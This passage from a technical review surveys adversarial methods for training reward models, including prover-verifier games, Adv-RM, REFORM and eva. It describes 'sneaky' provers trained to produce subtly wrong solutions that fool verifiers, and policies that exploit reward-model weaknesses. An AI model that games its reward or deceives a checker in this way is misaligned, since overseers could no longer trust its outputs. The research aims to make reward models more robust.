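where λ controls the size of the step. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the human data contain the first 80% of the time while the policy gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the policy's probability for it rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%. Each round closes half of the remaining gap in log-odds, so the gains shrink.

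In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 prompts improved its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations. The first iteration added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. Training for longer on the first iteration's pairs did not match the second iteration's score, which suggests that fresh responses helped. But the second iteration also had twice as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harder pairs.

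Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the policy can become. In this experiment, the UltraChat answers came from OpenAI's models, so those models set the limit rather than humans. SPIN generates pairs whose two answers grow more alike over the rounds, and the policy's implicit reward changes every round, but again nothing orders the pairs within a round.

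Later results suggest that always labelling the expert answer as better than the policy's can do harm on harder tasks. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) ran a baseline similar to SPIN, with up to three rounds of DPO that applied this rule to fresh responses from the policy. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% after imitation training but only 36.9% after its best round of DPO. The same procedure raised a 3-billion-parameter model's poetry score from 57.4 to 69.8 out of 100, as judged by GPT-5.

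### Labels from checkable answers

Where someone can check an answer, the label needn't depend on who wrote the response. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) uses this in a game based on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, earns reward for writing solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rates as convincing. The solutions must be correct when the prover is in its "helpful" role and incorrect when it is in its "sneaky" role.

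The verifier is a reward model trained with the ranking loss on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. The known answer determines which is preferred. In each round, the verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the growing variety of solutions carries over.

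The sneaky solutions made harder adversarial pairs over the rounds because their errors became more subtle. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. GPT-4's average rating of the parts of a sneaky solution rose, but its rating of the worst part stayed very low. The solutions were still wrong, so the labels remained correct. People with little time also found the later solutions harder to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot study behind this finding had design flaws.

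The verifier improved as well. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against it, and in later rounds these provers generally needed more steps to find a convincing wrong solution. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's training compute remained exploitable until the fourth round. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack within a limit of 8,000 steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable.

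The choice of reward also mattered. When the prover received a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness didn't fit its role, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Correct labels therefore don't remove the shortcut that affects golden answers.

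Another variant was closer to ordinary RLHF. The prover had no assigned role and maximised the verifier's score until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. Correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run then went into the verifier's next training set. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier.

Of the games discussed so far, the prover-verifier game is the closest to an adversarial curriculum. It generates pairs, updates the reward model, and produces errors that are increasingly hard to spot, although the verifier still trains on a mix of old and new solutions. Its main restriction is that the answers must be known. Kirchner and colleagues used a single, fairly easy dataset and left human preference data to future work.

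### Games since 2025

Recent work has mostly kept the game and tried to make it more stable. GAD provides the clearest evidence for updating the discriminator during training. In one GAD experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on responses from a fixed student and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student was exploiting the discriminator's preferences with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator instead kept training on the student's current responses, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. However, they chose each model's checkpoint by the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable response lengths, so the final scores could fail to reflect some instability.

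GAD carries the same discriminator forward throughout training, as the failed version of APO did. But APO trains each model for a full pass through its data, while GAD updates both on every batch, which may keep either from getting far ahead of the other. The balance between the models at the start also matters. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when both models had preliminary training, 49.0 when the discriminator had none, and 49.7 when the student had none.

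Cai and colleagues addressed the problem that arises when the policy's answers become hard to distinguish from the expert's. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. In an early version, the critic judged one answer at a time, and its judgments approached random guessing as the policy improved, which made the reward very noisy. In the final version, the critic compares an expert answer with the policy's and can also declare a tie.

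This works because the critic earns a partial reward for declaring a tie. Suppose it earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for a wrong choice and 0.55 for a tie. It then does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy receives a steady partial reward for the tie, whereas a forced guess would have given it 1 or 0 more or less at random. The label rule still holds, since the critic never earns more for choosing the policy's answer, but the critic no longer has to pick a winner between equally good answers.

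RARO also stores old answers and mixes them into the critic's training so that the critic can still detect earlier errors. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy on mathematics problems with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 35.4% without the stored answers. Imitation alone gave 35.7%, and reinforcement learning with a real answer checker gave 50.9%, so the full method closed just over a third of the gap between them.

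Two papers from September 2026 make similar changes to GAD. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which student responses it trains on, and keeps older comparisons to steady the reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* recalibrates the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt.

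Other researchers have reintroduced checkable answers into the game. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a reward for verified correctness to the reward from a discriminator, which captures qualities of the human examples that a checker misses. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator alters a correct reasoning step to make it wrong, and the reward model learns to detect the error. Both models' rewards depend on whether the altered step is actually wrong, so the generator gains nothing by producing a step that is still correct. Most open-ended prompts have no such check, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead trains a generator to search for responses that the reward model overrates.

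## How can a generator search for responses the reward model overrates?

An overrated response has a high score but low quality, so finding one requires a measure of quality besides the score. Human ratings are too expensive for the thousands of responses that a search goes through. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech use a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and the other scores low. They then use these responses as the rejected halves of new preference pairs and retrain the first reward model.

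### Setting two reward models against each other

Call the target of the search R₁ and the second reward model R₂. The researchers rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make them comparable. The simplest aim would be the largest possible gap between the two scores. But a large gap can also occur when both models rate a response highly and one of them rates it much more highly, and such a response may well be good. The policy therefore maximises

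R₁ − λR₂,

where λ is a weight well above 1 (the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12). The table shows the result with λ = 10 for two answers to the question about the Moon. The scores are invented.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete answer | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Polished answer about the Earth's shadow | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 16.0 |

The gap is 2.5 in both rows, so a search for disagreement alone would rank the two answers equally. With the weight of 10, the wrong answer is worth 18 points more because R₂ gives it a low score.

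Another problem with such a large weight is that it can favor responses that neither model overrates. If the policy writes random letters, which score −2 with R₁ and −3 with R₂, the objective is −2 + 30 = 28, higher than for either answer in the table. Adv-RM prevents this with a threshold, T(x), which is R₁'s average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. A response's reward is R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ scores it above the threshold, and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise.

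The paper is inconsistent about the sign of this constant. The formula is R₁ − C, but the appendix sets C to −25, which would add 25 points. The random letters would then get 23 points and still beat the answer about the Earth's shadow. The researchers presumably meant to subtract 25, which gives the random letters −27, because the constant's stated purpose is to make any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it.

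The adversarial policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. At each step of reinforcement learning, it writes four responses to a prompt, and training reinforces those with higher rewards than the others. The researchers collect responses from the whole run and keep those that pass two tests. R₁ must score the response above the threshold, and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's responses (a z-score above 1.96). If those values follow a normal distribution, about one in forty of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test.

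### Success against a known standard

The researchers first tried the search in a synthetic experiment based on one by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model supplied the gold reward and relabelled an existing set of preference pairs. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models, trained on the relabelled pairs in different orders, served as R₁ and R₂. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded only if R₁ scored the response above average for its prompt and the gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

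On the training prompts, 92.9% of attacks met this criterion. The rate was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold, as expected from the invented scores. On held-out prompts, every attack by the full method succeeded. The researchers generated four responses for each prompt and counted only the one with the largest weighted difference, which probably raised these figures.

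They also trained a policy to maximise R₁ alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Only 1.3% of its responses to held-out prompts met the strict criterion. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The policy in games like APO also tries only to raise its reward. Such a policy exploits the reward model to some extent, but in this experiment it rarely produced the clearly bad, highly rated responses that make the most useful adversarial pairs.

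### Is disagreement a sign of low quality?

Adv-RM depends on the assumption that a response is likely to be bad if the two reward models disagree about it. The researchers tested this in the synthetic experiment by measuring the correlation between disagreement and gold reward. Among responses from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless as a guide to quality. Among responses from the adversarial policy, it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in gold reward (0.7² = 0.49).

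R₁'s scores were similar in the two sets of responses, so the larger disagreements in the adversarial set must come mostly from low R₂ scores. The correlation of −0.70 indicates that R₂ is usually right when it scores a response far lower than R₁ does. R₂ may be right less often outside the experiment, where it has not learned from the gold model that judges the responses. Small disagreements seem to be mostly training noise.

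Other researchers have subtracted disagreement from the reward as a penalty while the policy trains. In experiments, such ensembles slowed reward exploitation but didn't prevent it. The weak correlation on ordinary responses may be one reason, since the penalty would add noise to the reward for most of what a policy writes. Adv-RM avoids this noise by using only extreme disagreement, and only to find training pairs.

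Neither use helps with an error that both reward models make. If both favour length, a long, wrong answer might score 2 on each. Adv-RM's objective for that answer would be 2 − 20 = −18, so the search would avoid it. The researchers acknowledge that they can miss a bad response if all the reward models rate it highly. Two models trained on the same pairs in a different order probably share many errors, so a second model with different training data should help the search find more overrated responses.

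### Success rates depend on the judge

The researchers then attacked three large reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. In each case, R₂ was another strong reward model. There was no gold reward this time, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if R₁ scored the adversarial response above another response but a judge preferred the other one. The judges were four human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each response, and two language models.

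| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the result depends heavily on the judge. The researchers point out that adversarial responses may fool language models too, in which case the human figure is the better one. They also showed each pair to Llama 405B in both orders and counted inconsistent preferences against the attack, which may have contributed to the difference between judges. But Llama 405B confirmed slightly more attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model than the human judges did, so it was not simply a stricter judge. The human figures for the two Nemotron models have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

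Adv-RM labels each adversarial response as the worse one without checking, so these rates show how reliable its training labels are. In ordinary datasets, most pairs with very negative margins are probably mislabelled, as the relabelling experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggested. The pairs that Adv-RM finds also have negative margins, but people confirmed between 79% and 100% of the labels in these tests. A deliberate search can therefore find pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong but that have fairly reliable labels. Such pairs are rare in existing data. Some label noise remains, and a developer who relied on Llama 405B to check the labels would have discarded most of the pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

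The overrated responses mostly had obvious faults, such as repetition, stray text or missing punctuation. Each reward model had its own weaknesses. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other at all. Adversarial pairs made for one reward model may therefore be of little use for another, and have to be regenerated when the model changes.

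### Retraining the reward model

The researchers pair each adversarial response with an ordinary response from the starting policy and treat the ordinary one as preferred. They choose an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average for the prompt, which makes it unlikely to be a poor one. R₁ still scores the adversarial response higher, so the margin is negative and the pair gets a weight of more than 0.5 in training.

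They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. A new adversarial policy then searches for errors in this model, and they add the resulting pairs to the same dataset for the next retraining. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeed. This is good evidence that the reward model resists this search, but a stronger policy or a different R₂ might still find errors.

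The main benefit was more stable policy training. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences, then used them to train policies of the same size. With an Adv-RM reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one, measured using two language models and a separate reward model.

In the synthetic experiment, Adv-RM raised the peak gold reward only slightly. It made a larger difference as training continued, because the gold reward stayed high and the responses grew little in length. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But outside such experiments, developers have no gold reward to tell them when to stop, so a reward model that can be used for longer training is still useful.

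Adv-RM raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, only slightly, from 83.3% with conventional training to 84.0%. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on the easy ones. RewardBench isn't an independent test here, because the researchers also used it to decide which version of each reward model to keep.

In the synthetic experiment, policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more. The Adv-RM paper suggests that the adversarial responses may be too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever earns the most reward, so thousands of responses may share a few faults. Adv-RM also labels every adversarial response as rejected, so with enough pairs the reward model could learn to recognise the adversarial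 policy's writing, the same kind of shortcut as in APO.

Two rounds gave the best policies, with minimal gain after that. Those two rounds took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adv-RM generates its pairs, targets them at the current reward model and updates that model after each round, so it has most of the parts of an adversarial curriculum. It doesn't order the pairs from easy to hard, and the researchers don't report whether the faults became subtler in the second round, as they did in the prover-verifier game.

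### Finding errors during decoding

Most of Adv-RM's extra computing goes into training the adversarial policies. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), replaces that training with guided decoding, which changes how an existing policy chooses its words. REFORM searches for good responses that the reward model underrates as well as bad responses that it overrates.

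To find a good response that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a policy already trained on the human preferences. At each step, it takes the policy's five most probable next tokens (words or parts of words), adds each to the response so far, and has the reward model score the five results. It then favours the token that gives the lowest score. Because all five tokens are likely under a well-trained policy, the content should stay acceptable even as the score falls.

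REFORM searches for overrated bad responses with a policy trained on the same preference pairs with the labels flipped, favouring the tokens that get the reward model's highest scores. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an approximation because predicting the score of every possible continuation would take far too much computing.

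Choosing tokens by reward alone can produce incoherent text, so the method also takes fluency into account. For an underrated response, it should minimise

r(x, response so far + token) − α · log π(token),

where π(token) is the token's probability under the policy and α sets the weight of fluency. One version of the paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour improbable tokens. Suppose α is 0.1, one token has a reward of −0.5 and a probability of 0.5, and another has a reward of −0.6 and a probability of 0.01. With the minus sign, the two values are about −0.43 and −0.14, so the common token wins. With the plus sign they are −0.57 and −1.06, and the rare token wins for a tiny reduction in reward.

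The version that Pathmanathan and Huang prepared for a 2026 workshop has the minus sign, and the code also reverses the sign of the rewards. The code then converts the rewards to probabilities and adds each token's probability under the policy, which makes more fluent tokens more likely to be chosen. It samples the next token from the result, so it doesn't always choose the best-scoring token, whereas the formula does.

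### Turning easy pairs into adversarial ones

REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Pathmanathan and Huang choose them because earlier work found that low-loss pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The same relabelling experiment suggests that their labels are also the most trustworthy, which is a reason to use them even though the reward model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin and they have almost no weight in training.

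The reward model fails if it scores a good variant of the preferred response below the original rejected response, or a bad variant of the rejected response above the original preferred response. REFORM searches for such variants, pairs each one with the original response it was compared with, and keeps the label. This turns an easy pair with a reliable label into an adversarial pair whose label is, ideally, just as reliable. In one example, the reward model gave −1.21 to a clear refusal with erratic capitals and spelling, and 2.08 to a response that complied with a harmful request.

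The label is correct only if the variant is still good or bad, as intended. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check how well the variants met this condition. On preferred responses, the search found failures more effectively than methods that don't use the reward model, including prompting a language model to change named attributes. On rejected responses, those methods did about as well as the search. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens instead of five uncovered more overrated responses, but they were less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five.

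The additions increased a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and a safety dataset called BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both grew by 10%, or two new pairs for each pair selected. This would mean every variant counted as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps Pathmanathan and Huang report in the search for overrated responses. The figures may instead be the intended sizes.

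A reward model retrained from scratch on the larger dataset lost a little accuracy on unaltered test pairs, falling from 63.3% to 62.7% on the dialogues and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each figure comes from 512 test pairs and has a standard error of about 2 points, so these losses could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone was much worse. Accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, or 52.3% with an extra term that kept the model's internal representations near their original values. APO's reward model got worse in a similar way when it was trained without the term for human preferences. In both cases the generated pairs helped only when combined with ordinary ones.

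To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter the test responses by adding length, capitals, repetition or misspellings, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy dropped. In the peer-reviewed version of July 2026, they report that robustness improved by an average of 35–45% across models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though robustness to capitalization dropped slightly.

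The paper defines the measure so that the altered response is always the preferred one. The test therefore shows how well the reward model recognises a good response in an unusual form. It gives little information about the opposite error, a high score for a bad response, which is what reward exploitation depends on. The policies provide some indirect evidence. On BeaverTails, policies trained with the REFORM reward model gave responses that Gemini rated slightly less harmful than those from policies trained with the original. The responses were about as readable, and their diversity changed only slightly, with some measures up and others down.

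REFORM generates adversarial pairs for the current reward model and then retrains it, but Pathmanathan and Huang ran this process only once, not in a series of rounds with rising difficulty. They also note that the method finds examples of failures without explaining them, and that no search through text can generate every possible failure.

### Edits that should not raise the score

Another way to get reliable labels is to make a change that cannot plausibly improve a response, such as adding a typing error or an unrelated sentence. If the score rises, the reward model has made a mistake, and nobody needs to judge the result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, applies this idea to reward models and to two kinds of model used in search engines. Retrievers find passages that may answer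 a query, and rerankers sort those passages by relevance. All of these models score text, so the same attacks and training can work for all of them.

During training, each response y gets an altered version, y′, and the loss gains the term

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

The penalty is 0.25w if the edit raises the score by 0.5, and zero if the edit lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Tamber and colleagues use simple edits to letters and words, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, and inserted sentences. In another method, they add small disturbances to the numbers that represent the tokens, in the direction that most increases the ranking loss, and train the model to still rank the pair correctly. They also tried training the model to give paraphrases the same score, but this barely improved robustness.

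None of these methods trains a generator to look for errors, although separate language models wrote the paraphrases. The simple edits and inserted sentences don't depend on the reward model, whereas the gradient-guided swaps and the disturbances are recalculated for the current reward model at every step. The swaps and disturbances therefore adapt to the reward model much more often than Adv-RM, which adapts only after a whole round. But they make only one small change at a time and can't write a new response with a new kind of fault.

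Tamber and colleagues trained each method at three strengths, set by w or by the size of the disturbance. They defined medium strength as the setting with the lowest loss on ordinary held-out pairs. The low and high settings were well below and above it, but still had a lower loss than a model without adversarial training. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength. The attacks edited a rejected response for up to 512 rounds, until it outscored the preferred one. The percentages are success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets. For inserted sentences, success means any rise in the score of a preferred response.

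| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
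| Combined methods | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against one type of edit helped most against that type and somewhat less against others. None of the methods helped much against plausible word swaps, which a language model proposes to fit the context. The combined model still failed on 97% of these attacks, although they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. At high strength, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of such swaps to 42%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded in about 90% of cases. A reward model robust to one generator may therefore remain vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* similarly argues that models that check reasoning steps can overlook unfamiliar errors if their training examples never change.

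The results also depend on how hard the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues attacked retrievers with simple edits, which succeeded in 72% of attacks on the ordinary model and 9% of those on the adversarially trained one. When they allowed four times as many steps and a wider search, the success rates rose to almost 100% and 78%. Attacks on Adv-RM may have stopped succeeding after two rounds partly because the search was similarly limited.

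More preference data and larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million preference pairs. Simple edits succeeded in 86% of attacks on the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% on the one with 3 billion and 84% on the one with 8 billion. Inserted sentences raised the score most often in the largest model.

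### Medium and high strength in policy training

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models. They compared an ordinary reward model with two that combined all the methods except paraphrasing, one at medium strength and one at high strength. The policies and reward models in the main comparison each had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash judged the policies' responses to about 1,800 prompts.

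With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary one and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The high-strength results were almost the same, with 46.5% wins and 42.5% losses under the weaker penalty, and 45.8% wins and 38.9% losses under the stronger one. These advantages were statistically significant but small, at about 0.1 points or less on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference between medium and high strength was not significant.

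The policies trained with the more robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, with the smallest KL divergence at high strength. Their responses were better despite less drift, as one would expect if the policy had fewer errors to exploit. But the experiment had no gold reward, so it can't show directly that exploitation decreased, and the language model that judged the responses may have its own weaknesses.

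The high-strength reward model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting held-out preferences, with a loss of 0.158 against 0.157, but policies trained with it were better. Adv-RM likewise improved only slightly on RewardBench but kept training stable for much longer. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs depends on responses already collected, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. So a developer who chose between reward models by held-out accuracy alone could reject the one that produces the better policy.

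All of these methods take their prompts from existing datasets. They can expose errors in how a reward model judges responses to those prompts, but they can't find types of requests that the datasets don't contain.

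## How can a generator make harder prompts?

A generator can also write the prompts, searching for requests that the current policy handles badly. The policy then trains on its own responses to them. This can add kinds of request that the original dataset lacks. The main difficulty is deciding what to reward the generator for, because a policy can fail on a prompt without learning anything from it.

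### Why failure is a poor target

Rewarding the generator whenever the policy does badly, the obvious choice, encourages it to write impossible prompts, because those are the simplest way to make the policy fail. Nobody can answer "How many grains of dust lay on the Moon on 3 May 1200?" or a string of random words. If every response is equally useless, training has no better response to reinforce. The prompt also stays impossible however good the policy becomes, so the generator can keep earning its full reward without producing anything else.

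*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this problem with simulated mazes. A generator placed the walls, start and goal, and an agent learned to find its way. When the generator's reward was the negative of the agent's, it tended to build mazes with no path to the goal. Placing everything at random didn't work well either, because the result rarely looked like a maze and didn't get harder as the agent improved.

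An earlier solution is asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017. One agent carries out a task, and a second agent has to do the same. The first agent aims for the simplest task that the second can't yet complete. Every task is possible, because the first agent has just done it. However, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the first agent can only propose tasks within an existing environment. Their method, PAIRED, uses a generator to change the environment and an additional agent to test whether the task is possible.

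### Minimax regret

PAIRED rewards its generator for regret, or how far the agent falls short of the best attainable reward. That reward is unknown, so two agents attempt each maze. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison:

regret ≈ antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward.

In PAIRED, the generator earns a reward only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist. The difference between the two agents' rewards is called the regret. It is zero when both do equally well, including in an impossible maze, where both get nothing. The antagonist trains to increase the regret and the protagonist trains to reduce it. To make the estimate less noisy, each agent makes several attempts, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best.

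If quicker solutions earn more, the antagonist gets its highest rewards in easy mazes. The generator therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, it no longer produces regret, and the generator has to build a harder one. Difficulty can therefore rise without a schedule.

Under the minimax regret rule, the best policy is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. Dennis and colleagues use the following example to compare this rule with judging policies by their worst reward.

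| Policy | Reward on task 1 | Reward on task 2 | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A has the higher worst-case reward, although it never achieves anything. B is better under minimax regret because it gives up one point on task 2 to gain 100 on task 1. For a chat model, A might be a policy that declines every request, and task 2 might be a question without an answer.

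Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows the minimax regret rule if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist cannot jointly do better against it. They also prove that a policy following this rule succeeds wherever success is possible, as long as a single policy can succeed in all those cases and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. These conditions are hard to guarantee for language models. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and responses to open-ended prompts range from poor to excellent with no clear line between failure and success.

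In the maze experiments, agents trained with PAIRED also did better in mazes that people had designed. They reached the goal of a labyrinth in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for agents whose generator was rewarded when they failed and none for agents trained on random layouts. In another maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. In another experiment, the generator disturbed the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting the strength of these disturbances, the generator rewarded for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task possible.

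### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, apply regret to chat models. Their method, eva, has a "creator" that produces prompts and a "solver", the policy, that answers them. It doesn't train an antagonist. Instead, the policy answers each prompt several times, and the spread of the reward model's scores serves as the estimate of regret:

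informativeness = highest score − lowest score.

A version that makes new prompts continuously during training subtracts the average score instead of the lowest, which is close to PAIRED's estimate with one model playing both agents. (The paper prints regret as the policy's reward minus the best attainable, the reverse of the usual sign, but then takes the absolute value, so the choice of prompts is unaffected.)

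Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes six responses to every prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The creator draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their informativeness.
3. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts, for example by adding constraints or reasoning steps, or by moving to a new topic.
4. The policy answers a mixture of about 80% rewritten and 20% original prompts. For each one, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

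In one of the paper's examples, the original task is to write pseudocode and C# code for a program that manages transactions across several computers. The second rewrite adds unit tests to the task, and the fourth changes it to building a Java system that manages cloud services.

The creator adapts by choosing which prompts to rewrite, but the rewriting itself follows fixed instructions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model receives no feedback about rewards, so it can't learn which changes make a prompt useful. The models they list for this step include Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma model they trained, so some of the prompts may have come from a stronger model than the policy.

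### Three prompts and their informativeness

The table shows invented scores for three prompts, each with six responses.

| Prompt | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score | Highest − lowest | Highest − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good: "Why does the Moon have phases?" | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All bad: "How many grains of dust lay on the Moon on 3 May 1200?" | −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
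| Mixed: "Why does a crescent Moon seem to face the other way in Australia?" | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The policy has already mastered the first prompt, and its six responses to the second are all invented numbers, so they are equally useless. On the third, some responses explain that people in the southern hemisphere see the Moon the other way up, while others wrongly claim that a different side is lit. The policy can answer this prompt well but doesn't do so reliably. If these were the only prompts, the creator would draw the third about 88% of the time (3.0 out of 3.4).

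Ye and colleagues found some support for this measure when they reversed it to favour prompts with the smallest spread. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the reversed version raised the policy's win rate only from 51.6% to 52.3%, while the normal version raised it to 60.1%. Choosing prompts uniformly raised it to 57.5%, so the rewriting helped even without the measure.

However, the best of six responses may be far from the best attainable. Suppose all six responses wrongly give the Earth's shadow as the cause of the Moon's phases. The prompt is answerable and the true regret is large, but the spread is small, so eva rates the prompt as uninformative, like the question about grains of dust. PAIRED's antagonist could reveal the difference between the two prompts if it learned to answer this one correctly. With eva, the prompt counts as informative only if the policy occasionally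 produces a good response.

With this measure, harder prompts don't necessarily produce harder preference pairs. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is the reward model's margin for the pair in step 4. Because eva favours a large difference, it selects prompts that are difficult for the policy but whose responses are easy for the reward model to tell apart. Ye and colleagues present this as an advantage, since such pairs should reduce the DPO loss the most.

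### When noise looks like informativeness

A reward model can also give different scores to responses of equal quality. Suppose the prompt is a meaningless string of words, and all six responses ask what the user meant. If the reward model favours length, it might score the shortest response −1.0 and the longest 2.0. The informativeness is then 3.0, the same as for the mixed prompt, although the policy has nothing useful to learn. The pair would train the policy to ask for clarification at greater length, and the creator would probably choose the prompt for rewriting.

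Random errors have a similar effect. If six responses are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.27. This is over six times the informativeness of the first prompt in the table. Sampling more responses increases the expected difference, to about 1.77 with sixteen. Subtracting the average score instead of the lowest roughly halves the effect.

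Reward models are likely to make larger errors on unfamiliar prompts, and each round of rewriting may move the prompts further from those the reward models were trained on. Ye and colleagues list this mismatch as one possible reason why eva's gains shrink over time. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies a related failure in self-play preference optimization (SPPO), one of the methods that Ye and colleagues combined with eva. Policies degenerated when the model judging them confidently preferred one of two responses with almost the same meaning. *S-SPPO* proposes neutralising the training signal from such pairs. Checking for similar meaning could also remove the meaningless prompt above, but not if the equally useless responses differed in content.

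### What eva achieved

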